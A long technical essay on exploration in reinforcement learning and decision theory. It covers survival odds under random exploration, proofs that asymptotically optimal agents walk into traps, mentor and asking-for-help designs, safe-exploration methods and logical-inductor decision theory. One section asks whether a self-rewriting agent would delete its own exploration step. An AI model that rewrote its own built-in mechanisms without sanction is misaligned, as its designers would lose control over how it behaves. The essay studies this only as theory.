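### How long an explorer survives

Suppose an agent has ten actions at every step and one of them is fatal. The agent never takes that action deliberately, but when it explores it picks uniformly among the ten. If it explores with probability ε = 0.01, it dies with probability 0.001 at each step, and its chance of surviving N steps is 0.999^N.

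If it explores with probability 1/n at step n, its chance of surviving is

(1 − 1/10) · (1 − 1/20) · (1 − 1/30) · … · (1 − 1/(10N))

which for large N is about 0.94 · N^(−0.1).

| Probability of exploring at step n | Alive after 1,000 steps | After 10,000 | After a million | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/n | 47% | 37% | 24% | 0 |
| 1/n² | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

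Fading exploration helps a great deal. At the rate 1/n, the agent's chance of survival halves only when the time it has to survive grows about a thousandfold, but that chance still tends to zero. The agent in the last row has a good chance of living forever only because it explores fewer than twice on average, mostly at the start, and then stops.

No exploration schedule avoids this choice. The chance of death at each step is one tenth of the chance of exploring, so their sums over time are either both finite or both infinite. If they are infinite, the Borel–Cantelli argument that guarantees the agent will try every good action infinitely often also guarantees that it will try the fatal one. Deterministic exploration does not help by itself. UCB starts by pulling every arm once, so an agent using it would die within ten rounds.

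The calculation assumes that the agent uses none of its knowledge when it explores. Even an agent that had read many warnings about the fatal action would still pick it in a tenth of its explorations.

### Agents that become optimal everywhere

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent with the very strong guarantee of asymptotic optimality cannot both learn everything it needs and avoid the danger, however cleverly it explores.

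The guarantee is strong asymptotic optimality, which means that in every computable environment, the value of the agent's policy converges with probability 1 to the best value available from its current position. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any accuracy. Strong asymptotic optimality is weaker than sublinear regret measured from the start, because an agent that has fallen into a trap can still be strongly asymptotically optimal.

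The theorem also needs an assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that the agent's prospects do not approach the maximum possible reward forever. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent tries some course of action only five times, although the situation in which it could try it keeps recurring.
2. There is a computable environment that is identical to the true one until the sixth try and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards.
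3. The agent never makes a sixth try, so it cannot tell the two environments apart. In the second one it passes up the maximum reward again and again, which contradicts its guarantee.
4. The agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
5. If one of these courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least p each time, its chance of surviving m separate tries is at most (1 − p)^m, which tends to zero.

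The agent can avoid destroying itself only if its opportunities to do so disappear. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer do anything fatal has lost much of its power to act. They give the example of mental hospitals, where even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, states the result more bluntly, writing that "essentially it will die".

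The theorem sets no timetable, and it covers only agents whose guarantee extends to every computable environment. A learner that explores with probability 1/t has no such guarantee, because it can miss effects that appear only at very rare moments, so the survival calculation applies to it instead. The theorem also applies to agents that explore much more intelligently than by choosing random actions. Cohen and colleagues name three, including one based on Thompson sampling, that are doomed even without the No Heaven assumption. The danger therefore comes from the guarantee that the agent will learn everything, whatever method of exploration it uses.

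People do not keep this promise. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs can also stop exploring. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and there is an even chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent tries the second action early on. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it believes there is only about a 1% chance that the date is still ahead, so it stops. An agent with the optimality guarantee has to keep trying the second action forever.

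### An agent afraid of hell

Stopping exploration brings back the danger of lock-in, which can be severe. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, an idealised agent that favours simple environments. How simple an environment is depends on the programming language used to describe it. They prove that a bad choice of language can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, however foolish.

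Take any computable policy π, and let ξ be AIXI's beliefs under an ordinary prior. Define a "hell" environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and that pays 0 forever once the agent departs from π. Now give hell a prior weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of η/2, where η is a small number. While the agent follows π, both make the same predictions, so no observation can shift their relative weights. The agent's probability for hell stays at

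1/(1 + η)

and the most it can expect from departing from π is η/(1 + η), on a scale where the maximum is 1.

With η = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell and values a deviation at 0.0099 or less. If it expects 0.02 from carrying on, it does so, even if another action would really give a reward of 1 forever. Any reward above zero after a deviation would refute the belief, but the belief keeps the agent from deviating. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction by giving every environment in the class its own copy in which deviation leads to hell.

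Leike and Hutter note that adding an exploration component can alleviate the problem. It would free this agent almost at once, but if hell were real, it would send the agent there just as quickly. The agent can't work out which case it is in by waiting or by thinking about past data, because its experience before its first deviation is the same in both.

Appel argues in *Musings on Exploration* that this should not matter much in practice. A law of nature that takes effect only when the agent performs one particular action takes extra bits to describe, so a reasonable prior would give it little weight. Real dangers also tend to leave evidence that an agent can find without taking the dangerous action. Small nuclear tests show what a large arsenal would do, and a lower-energy experiment might reveal whether a giant particle accelerator would be dangerous.

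A commenter on the post thinks this is too optimistic. An agent's prior can include simple hypotheses under which something deliberately predicts well until a critical moment and then starts to manipulate the agent, and earlier evidence does not count against these hypotheses. The commenter also argues that what counts as a trap depends on how one describes one's uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If the outcome is truly random, A is simply the better choice. If some hidden law determines the outcome, the agent faces one of several deterministic worlds, and in some of them A is a trap. The agent makes the same decision under either description. On this view, designers can only hope for an agent that acts as well as possible given the designers' own beliefs, not for one that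 almost certainly survives every trap.

### Letting a mentor explore

An agent can avoid the dilemma if someone else already knows which actions are fatal. Several designs let the agent hand a decision to a trusted human or system and learn from their choice.

Cohen and colleagues' own design, Mentee, has beliefs about its environment and its mentor's policy. It maximises expected reward, except that it sometimes hands control to the mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn by doing so. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's long-run performance at least matches the mentor's and can exceed it. The proof assumes that the mentor's real policy is among those Mentee considers possible, and that Mentee gives little weight to rewards beyond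 some fixed horizon.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where falling into a trap meant a penalty of 30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. It also earned more than the three agents with optimality guarantees, which explored until they fell into traps.

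Mentee's exploration is safe, but when it acts for itself it may still generalise badly and enter a trap. The mentor must also not cause the disasters the designer fears, but need not be able to recognise them. Cohen and colleagues think this is an advantage over letting a human veto dangerous actions one by one. A person may avoid a complicated and deadly sequence of actions only because it would never occur to her, and fail to spot the danger if an agent proposed it.

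Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives explicit rates in a more limited setting. The agent knows that one of finitely many hypotheses is true. Each hypothesis describes a world with finitely many states and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a stretch of time. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it still takes seriously. If the advisor would never take that action under at least one of them, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor.

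The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must have at least some fixed probability of taking the best long-run action. A poor advisor can meet both conditions. In a bandit without traps, an advisor that pulls arms at random would qualify, so an agent that always delegated to it could do badly.

The bounds depend on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor γ, its horizon is roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that

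- total regret grows at most like H^(3/4)
- the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4), except with a probability that shrinks as H grows.

If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on total regret rises by a factor of 1,000, so the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth of what it was. The number of delegations rises by a factor of 10.

### Knowing when to ask

A real agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to judge whether a new one is familiar enough to handle without asking a mentor for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of these payoffs is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to get that chance close to the mentor's.

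They assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations, a condition they call local generalisation:

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe. If two situations are close, doing in one what the mentor would do in the other is almost as safe as doing the right thing.

Their first result is that, despite this assumption, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. To prove this, they divide the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Every action is safe at the boundaries, so the correct action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation, and asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.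 An agent that rarely asks therefore has to guess in most sections.

The positive result also depends on the assumption that the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless.

Their algorithm follows an ordinary learning method by default. Before taking an action, it asks the mentor for help if the current input is far from every earlier input where the mentor chose that action. The default method makes mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm each one can do. As the number of rounds grows, the gap between the agent's chance of survival and the mentor's shrinks to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help.

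Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many states, permanent consequences and no resets. If n numbers describe a situation, both the regret and the number of questions over T steps grow at most roughly like

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

This result is important in principle because the agent becomes self-sufficient without any prior knowledge of what is dangerous, but the guarantee is weak in practice. Ignoring constants, the agent would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps if one number describes each situation (n = 1) and more than 500,000 if ten numbers do (n = 10). Most real situations take far more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is barely better than linear. They also assume that the agent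 can measure exactly how far a new situation is from the old ones, but reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem.

The agent's safety is also measured against the mentor's. If the mentor is reckless, an agent that matches it perfectly is reckless too.

### Staying inside what is known

A mentor may not be available, especially when there are many more agents than supervisors. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent either abstains and receives a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. The reward for following the policy is at most 1, but it has no lower limit.

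If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an algorithm that always acts in the first round can provably have infinite expected regret from that round alone. If every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret, because the agent has no safe place to start learning.

The algorithm defines a trusted region around the familiar inputs, with a radius of log T for a run of T rounds. The agent always abstains outside this region, and inside it acts until it has evidence that acting is harmful in a particular part of the region. For inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the agent's average regret per round tends to zero as T grows, because the region expands and inputs outside it become rare.

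An agent that abstains does not learn what reward acting would have brought. The design therefore keeps the agent from correcting false beliefs about acting outside the trusted region, and the designer accepts the lost reward in exchange for safety. The method also needs an action that is always safe, which is not available in every setting, since an aircraft in flight, for example, cannot simply stop.

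Robotics researchers use similar ideas. A robot arm that pushes an object off a table cannot get it back without help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to detect irreversible states, avoid them and ask for help if they entered one. These agents needed less experience and fewer interventions than earlier methods on a set of continuous control tasks.

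Other methods start from a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe and expand it. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a condition of this kind. Let g(s) be the unknown safety level of state s, which must stay at or above a threshold h, and suppose that g changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the agent is confident that g(s′) is at least l, it may enter a new state s when

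l − L · ‖s − s′‖ ≥ h

For example, if l = 1, h = 0 and L = 2, every state within half a unit of s′ is safe to enter. If the agent's confidence bounds hold with probability 1 − δ, it has at least that probability of never visiting an unsafe state, however long it explores.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) presents a method that alternates between two steps. It finds the largest zone in which the agent can stay safe given what it knows, then explores within that zone to improve the agent's model of the world, which lets the zone grow. Yang, Zheng and Li prove that this process converges, and on classic control tasks it converged within a few rounds without breaking a safety constraint.

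These results show that an agent can explore a great deal without choosing actions at random from its full list. But they depend on safety changing gradually, with no sudden drops. An agent that expands outward from a safe zone may also never reach a better region on the far side of a dangerous one.

### Learning from simpler agents

A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* defends exploration on different grounds for agents built on logical inductors, arguing that such an agent learns mostly from the explorations of similar but simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 facing the five-and-ten problem, and see how the simpler agent's choice affects its payoff. Each agent has some chance of exploring disastrously, but few will.

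Appel replies that the usual design still explores infinitely often. Being able to learn from others doesn't make the agent explore any less.

The defence also leaves open who is harmed when a simpler agent explores. Perhaps nobody is, if the agent exists only in a simulation that reproduces the danger accurately. Kosoy doubts that this is always possible, because a simulation may not capture every detail of the physical world. If the simpler agents are earlier products already in use, their users and bystanders are harmed by the mistakes that the later agent learns from.

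Spreading exploration over many agents protects each of them only against disasters that stay local. Suppose 1,000 simpler agents each take one step, with the same 0.1% chance of a fatal exploration as in the survival calculation. The chance that none of them takes the fatal action is again 37%. If the damage is limited to the agent that causes it, the group loses one member on average, which may be acceptable given the information gained. But if the damage is shared, as it would be with a nuclear arsenal, there is a 63% chance that all of them are lost.

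The standard theory of logical-inductor agents cannot represent irreversible mistakes, because each day has its own separate utility and nothing the agent does on one day can ruin later days. Appel therefore thinks the theory is the wrong setting for studying exploration.

### Would an agent delete its exploration step?

Appel expects that any agent able to rewrite itself would remove a forced exploration step as it matured. AIXI, for example, already picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its beliefs, which includes trying something when it judges the risk worthwhile. By its own estimate, adding random actions can only lower that utility.

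Demski is not convinced that an agent would remove the exploration step, because it would keep a step it could see was useful. The chicken rule is the clearest case, since a proof-based agent may need it to reason about untaken actions, and it is never triggered if the agent's logic is sound. Demski compares the decision to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where how an agent would respond to the boxes' contents affects what it finds in them. Similarly, what the agent would do if it found a proof about its own action affects how well it can reason when it finds none. This tentatively answers Benson-Tilsen's question of whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule.

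Demski thinks the same considerations seem to apply to random exploration, but warns that the analogy may not hold once we better understand agents that reason with probabilities. Random exploration is obviously more dangerous, because the agent does sometimes explore, and in a world with traps a single exploratory action can be fatal.

Another comment on the post weakens Appel's argument from AIXI. The policy with the highest expected utility is usually too hard to compute, while some simple exploring algorithms need little computation. A real agent might therefore keep an exploration step because it cannot work out the policy that would make the step unnecessary.

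Demski's condition that the agent can see why the exploration step is useful is hardest to meet where the step matters most. Leike and Hutter's agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell. One exploratory action would show it that this is false, but the agent believes that action is almost certain to ruin it, so it would delete the exploration step if it could edit its own code.

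## Can an agent learn about untaken actions without forced random choices?

An agent without an exploration step would still need some way to learn the results of actions it favours less. An agent has the least reason to explore when it faces a choice only once.

### Is exploration a hack?

Suppose an agent that favours the $10 chooses between the $5 and the $10 only once. If it explores with probability 0.01 and picks each bill with equal probability when it does, exploration costs it an average of 2.5 cents. In a bandit problem, an agent can make up such a loss in later rounds, but here there are no later rounds.

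Commenters on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* disagree about this. One calls exploration a hack, because good decisions shouldn't require a trembling hand, and would rely instead on the natural uncertainty of an agent that hasn't finished thinking and could still find a good argument for any option. Someone asks why, in that case, nearly all bandit algorithms try inferior arms. The reply is that they do so to gain information for later rounds, whereas an agent in a one-shot problem explores only to make its conditional expectations well defined. One participant agrees that exploration is a hack but is happy to rely on it for now.

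The objection is right about the drawback of exploration, but unfinished thinking doesn't replace exploration. It only gives the agent the small amount of uncertainty that Garrabrant criticised, which doesn't make the agent's expectations about the $10 accurate.

The scheme in Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* has the same weakness. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) Its traders receive a possible action as input and bet on what would follow from it, so the agent gets separate predictions for each action. But the scheme scores traders only on their predictions for the action the agent takes. If the agent takes the $5, a trader can predict any payoff for the $10 without lowering its score. Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme as a baseline and expects it to suffer from spurious counterfactuals.

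### Learning from smaller cases

One reply to the objection is that a reasoning agent never faces a truly isolated choice, as Demski argues in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018, posted as abramdemski). A chess player thinking of moving a bishop plays out a game in her head, sees that it loses, and leaves the bishop where it is. Her real move depends on the imagined game, so the imagined game comes earlier in "logical time". An agent can likewise examine versions of its own problem in which everyone has less time to think, and treat them as earlier rounds. Even in a single prisoner's dilemma, it can play tit-for-tat by cooperating if the other player cooperates in those versions.

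As with learning from simpler agents that explore, the smaller cases contain information about the $10 only if some agent in them takes it. If all of them are greedy and share the same false belief, the larger agent sees a long record of agents taking the $5. The chess player avoids this because she knows the rules and can calculate what follows from any move. Treating every game as repeated also raises a familiar problem, since very many outcomes can be stable in repeated games, including nearly constant defection. abramdemski presents logical time as an aid to intuition and doesn't want anyone to take it too seriously.

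### Optimism, sampling and the value of information

When later rounds will actually take place, an agent can choose its experiments deliberately instead of at random. UCB (upper confidence bound) does this by adding a bonus to each arm's estimated reward, with larger bonuses for arms tried less often. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard bonus is √(2 log t / N(a)), where t is the current round and N(a) is the number of times arm a has been tried.

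The bonus limits how often UCB pulls an inferior arm. Suppose arm a is worse than the best arm by Δ, and every average is within its bonus of the true mean, as is nearly always the case. UCB then pulls arm a only while twice its bonus is at least Δ, which gives

N(a) ≤ 8 log T / Δ²

apart from a small constant. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, that is about 11,000 pulls. Lai and Robbins's minimum for arms that succeed 60% and 50% of the time was about 680, so this guarantee is loose, but it still holds exploration to about 1% of rounds. UCB makes no random choices, so an observer with the same records can calculate each pull in advance. The observer can also tell that UCB is exploring whenever it pulls an arm that doesn't have the highest average.

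An agent using Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and takes the action that is best under that hypothesis, so it takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best. Suppose a safe arm is known to pay 0.5, and a risky arm pays 1 or nothing with an unknown success rate. If the agent starts by considering all success rates equally likely and the risky arm fails once, there is a 1/4 chance that its rate is above 0.5, so the agent tries it again with probability 1/4. After five failures in a row, that probability is 1/64. A greedy Bayesian agent would stop trying the risky arm after the first failure.

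For arms whose reward is either 1 or 0, Thompson sampling matches Lai and Robbins's minimum regret in the long run. Unlike ε-exploration, it never tries an action the agent is sure is inferior, so the agent avoids dangers it already knows about. It has no separate exploration step, but an observer that knows the agent's beliefs can still identify any action that isn't the one the agent rates highest.

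A Bayesian agent that plans ahead needs no extra rule. It counts the value of information, meaning how much the result of an action would improve its later choices. If n rounds follow a single trial of action a, that value is

n · ( E[ max over b of E[U | b, result of a] ] − max over b of E[U | b] )

Suppose a safe arm pays 5, and the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that a second arm always pays 10 and a 70% chance that it always pays nothing. Trying the second arm once gives up 5 − 3 = 2 on average. It has a 30% chance of revealing an improvement of 5 in every later round, so with n later rounds the information is worth 1.5n on average. The trial is worthwhile if at least two rounds follow. With no later rounds, the information is worth nothing, which is the commenter's objection. If the agent gave the good possibility a probability of only 0.1%, it would need about 1,000 later rounds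 to justify a trial, and if it gave that possibility a probability of zero, it would never try the second arm.

This policy is guaranteed only to have the highest expected reward under the agent's own prior. Rothschild's seller follows such a policy and can still settle on the wrong price. An observer that knows the agent's beliefs can calculate the value of information and punish actions the agent takes to gain it, although an agent that foresees the punishment will subtract it from the expected reward of those actions.

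A good prior can also replace some trials. A commenter on *Open Problems Regarding Counterfactuals* suggests that this partly explains why people seldom get stuck. The world is regular, so someone who favours simple explanations can often guess correctly what an untried action would do. The commenter adds that this can't be the only explanation, because people sometimes need to experiment.

UCB and Thompson sampling are better than random choice at selecting which actions to try, but they still test one action at a time. If a predictor responds to the agent's habits, a single unusual action doesn't show what would happen if the agent had a different habit.

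### Exploring policies that others can foresee

*Predictable Exploration* starts from this defect. Demski's first idea was ε-exploration with an easily predicted random source, but this has two drawbacks. If the agent's own inductor can predict the exploration, the untaken actions again have negligible probability and their conditional expectations are unreliable. And in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates leads the other player to defect, so the agent learns to defect too.

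The revised proposal explores over policies instead of actions, and picks the policy with an early, weaker stage of the inductor. In the precise version by abramdemski, the agent does the following on day n:

```
1. run the inductor only as far as an early day f(n), such as log n
2. usually pick the policy with the highest expected utility at
   that day's prices; occasionally pick one pseudorandomly
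3. run the inductor on to day n
4. apply the policy to the prices of day n to get an action
```

A policy is now a program that takes the later prices and returns an action. The early stage cannot predict which policy the exploration step will pick, so it gets experience with all of them. A predictor that runs longer than the early stage can compute the choice and respond to it.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is weaker than the full agent but stronger than its early stage. The predictor foresees which action exploration picks, so the agent gets $1,000,000 when that action is "take only the closed box" and $1,000 when it is "take both boxes". From these results, the early stage learns to take one box. An agent that used all its computing power first would take both boxes, as in Agent Simulates Predictor. An agent using this method also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, because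 a policy of paying doesn't make disasters rarer, but the method fails in Troll Bridge.

Its main weakness is the choice of f. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent picks its policy for day 1,048,576 from the prices of day 20. If an inductor needs 100 days before its prices make sense, the agent won't choose sensibly until about day 10³⁰. A faster-growing f would shorten the wait, but the early stage might then become stronger than the predictor.

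abramdemski calls the method a "dirty trick" and gives no principled way to choose f. In a comment, Martín Soto argues that no general way exists. The early stage has to know enough to be sensible without knowing the facts that the agent would do better to ignore, and the agent can't sort facts into these two groups without first thinking about them.

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes an agent that starts with accurate beliefs about its own behaviour and then makes an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore. If the agent ignores the observation, it can get sensible conditional expectations from its earlier beliefs, but it loses any other information the observation contained. If it updates on the observation, some actions have probability zero and the original problem returns. Choosing a policy early avoids this only if the policy doesn't rely on conditional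 expectations later.

Proof-based agents probably can't use the same approach. A comment under *Predictable Exploration* explains that the agent would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does, but late enough to verify that the predictor's proofs can be trusted. A limited form of Löb's theorem makes it unlikely that any moment satisfies both conditions.

### NicerBot and its exploiters

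In the prisoner's dilemma, a useful policy responds to a forecast of the other player. NicerBot, the main example in *Predictable Exploration*, cooperates slightly more often than it expects the other player to:

P(NicerBot cooperates) = min(1, q + δ)

where q is the probability that the other player cooperates and δ is a small number. Take δ = 0.05 and the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects). An opponent that always defects averages 1.20. An opponent that cooperates 95% of the time makes NicerBot cooperate always, and averages 3.10. If the opponent foresees that exploration has picked NicerBot, it therefore has good reason to cooperate. The agent averages 2.85 in those rounds and learns to use NicerBot regularly.

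Two NicerBots each try to cooperate more often than the other, so both end up cooperating 100% of the time. But as *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* notes, NicerBot isn't a best response to itself, because a player facing one does better by cooperating only 95% of the time.

An opponent that is a logical-inductor agent comparing single actions always defects against NicerBot, whether it is evidential or causal, because it treats NicerBot's forecast as already settled. A shrewder opponent can teach the agent to be too generous by defecting against the ordinary NicerBot and cooperating only with a version that has a much larger δ. With δ = 0.5, an opponent that cooperates half the time gets certain cooperation in return and averages 4, while the agent averages 1.5. An agent that learns from the results of its policies may accept that outcome because mutual defection would give it only 1.

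*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes a safer policy, ProbabilisticFairBot, which receives one random sample from an accurate forecast of the other player's move and plays that move. It never cooperates more often than its opponent does, so nobody can exploit it, and two of them cooperate with certainty. However, the forecast comes from an idealised oracle, and a commenter points out that real agents would have to work out these forecasts themselves.

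### Hypotheses that bid for control

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a theory that tests hypotheses about how to act and doesn't require randomisation. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and states the reward to expect from it, which they call its promise. The agent also makes an estimate of its own reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
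- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent tests it infinitely often by following its recommendation. The agent may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The theory assigns no reward to options the agent doesn't take, so the agent needs no beliefs about them. An auction is enough to meet both conditions. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder, deducts the bid from that bidder's account and adds the reward the agent receives. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. Over time, the allowances to any one hypothesis add up to infinity, but the total given to all hypotheses per round shrinks to zero.

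In a repeated five-and-ten problem, with rewards scaled so that the $5 is worth 0.25 and the $10 is worth 0.5, the auction gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n · i²) in round n.

| Hypothesis | Recommends | Promises | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the $5 | 0.25 | Wins the first two rounds if it also wins ties |
| 2 | the $10 | 0.5 | Wins round 3 with a bid of 0.375, then can afford its full promise |
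| 3 | the $5 | 1 | First wins in round 52, loses about 0.25 and has to save up again |

Hypothesis 3 wins only five times in the first million rounds, so the agent takes the $10 in nearly all of them. A hypothesis that the $10 is worthless would have no effect, because it would never be the highest bidder. In the auction, a hypothesis that is pessimistic about an option can't stop a more optimistic one from saving up enough to try it, whereas Garrabrant's wealthy trader could hold down the price of the $10 with bets that were never settled.

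Comparing hypotheses by their average rewards, without promises, would not work. Suppose an agent chooses among numbers and receives the number it picks as its reward. It might test the rule "take the largest" mostly when every number is small, and test a worse rule when some are large. The worse rule would then have the higher average reward. Random testing would remove this bias, as it does in a medical trial. Promises make random testing unnecessary because the agent judges each hypothesis against the reward that hypothesis promised in that round.

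Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some easily identified option always gives the agent a reward of at least a certain computable amount when the agent takes it, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that amount. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees every choice, including tests, taking one box always pays $1,000,000, so the agent learns to do it. The guarantee doesn't cover a predictor that knows only the agent's usual choice, because an agent that usually takes both boxes would then find the box empty when it tests taking just one.

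The results for games are more permissive. Two such agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself with one fixed move, whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma that guaranteed payoff is 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies. The proof constructs agents that cooperate in most rounds. When one agent tests the hypothesis that defecting will yield 5, the other defects in the same round, so the tester gets only 1 and the hypothesis fails. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not that a given pair will cooperate.

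The agent still explores, and an observer that can run the auction can predict when. The theory also evaluates choices only by their immediate reward, so it doesn't protect the agent from traps. If a hypothesis kept predicting a reward of 1 for a fatal action, the agent would eventually take that action to test the hypothesis, unless its own estimate were already that high.

### Planning for the worst case

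An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some questions unanswered if it does well enough whatever the answer is. It keeps a set of possible worlds, and doesn't have to assign a probability to each. The agent built by Aryal and colleagues repeats three steps:

1. For each candidate policy, calculate the expected reward in every world in the set and keep the lowest figure.
2. Choose the policy whose lowest figure is highest, and draw an action from it.
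3. Update the set on the result. The value of outcomes that the observation has ruled out stays in the calculation as a fixed amount, which keeps later plans consistent with earlier ones.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1 and the closed box holds $10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the policy earns

10 · [ p(2α − 1) + (1 − α) ] + (1 − p)

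The expected payoff increases with p, the probability of taking one box, when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested, with results averaged over 1,000 episodes. It needed no exploration, but the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

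In another experiment, the agent lacks such knowledge. One arm succeeds between 30% and 70% of the time and another between 40% and 80%, and an unknown process resets both rates every round. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It wouldn't switch even if the first arm repeatedly did better, because an adversary might be making that arm look attractive. If the true rates happened to stay at 70% and 40%, the agent would lose 0.3 per round forever, as a stuck greedy learner would, although here the behavior is intended.

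Aryal and colleagues also tested learning with a possible trap. One arm succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%, and in risky worlds the better-looking arm sometimes gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent starts without any estimate of how likely a risky world is, while the Bayesian agents start with either an accurate probability or a badly wrong one.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
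|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, accurate prior | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, accurate prior | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, accurate prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, accurate prior | 1.5% | 1.6 |

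Thompson sampling barely helps when the prior is wrong, because it mostly draws safe worlds and so pulls the trapped arm. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this, but its caution leads to high regret in mostly safe worlds. Each pull of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 equals 99 such pulls. The agent's beliefs about an arm it avoids depend on which worlds its designer put in the set, a choice the designer has to make before any trial.

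### Agents that predict themselves

The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues rely even more on their prior. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, and it evaluates its actions as an evidential agent does. It can therefore expect an identical copy to make the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperate without experimenting first.

The prior makes such expectations likely because it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The agent can therefore learn about others from its own reasoning, but independent random exploration would break the link between its choices and theirs.

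The agent's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate if its prior gives the true universe a positive probability, a condition called a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange for agents that predict one another, since each one's beliefs must allow for the others'. Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor that manages it for a class including all computable universes. As the history h grows, the distance between the agent's predictions ξ and the truth μ then tends to zero with probability 1:

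D(ξ, μ | h) → 0

However, this covers only the history that occurs. Suppose the agent in a five-and-ten problem always takes the $5, but assigns probability 0.0001 to taking the $10 and getting nothing, and probability zero to taking it and getting $10. Its predictions are within 0.0001 of the truth by this measure, yet it expects to get nothing if it takes the $10. The error could keep shrinking while that expected payoff stayed at zero, as with the wealthy trader's prices.

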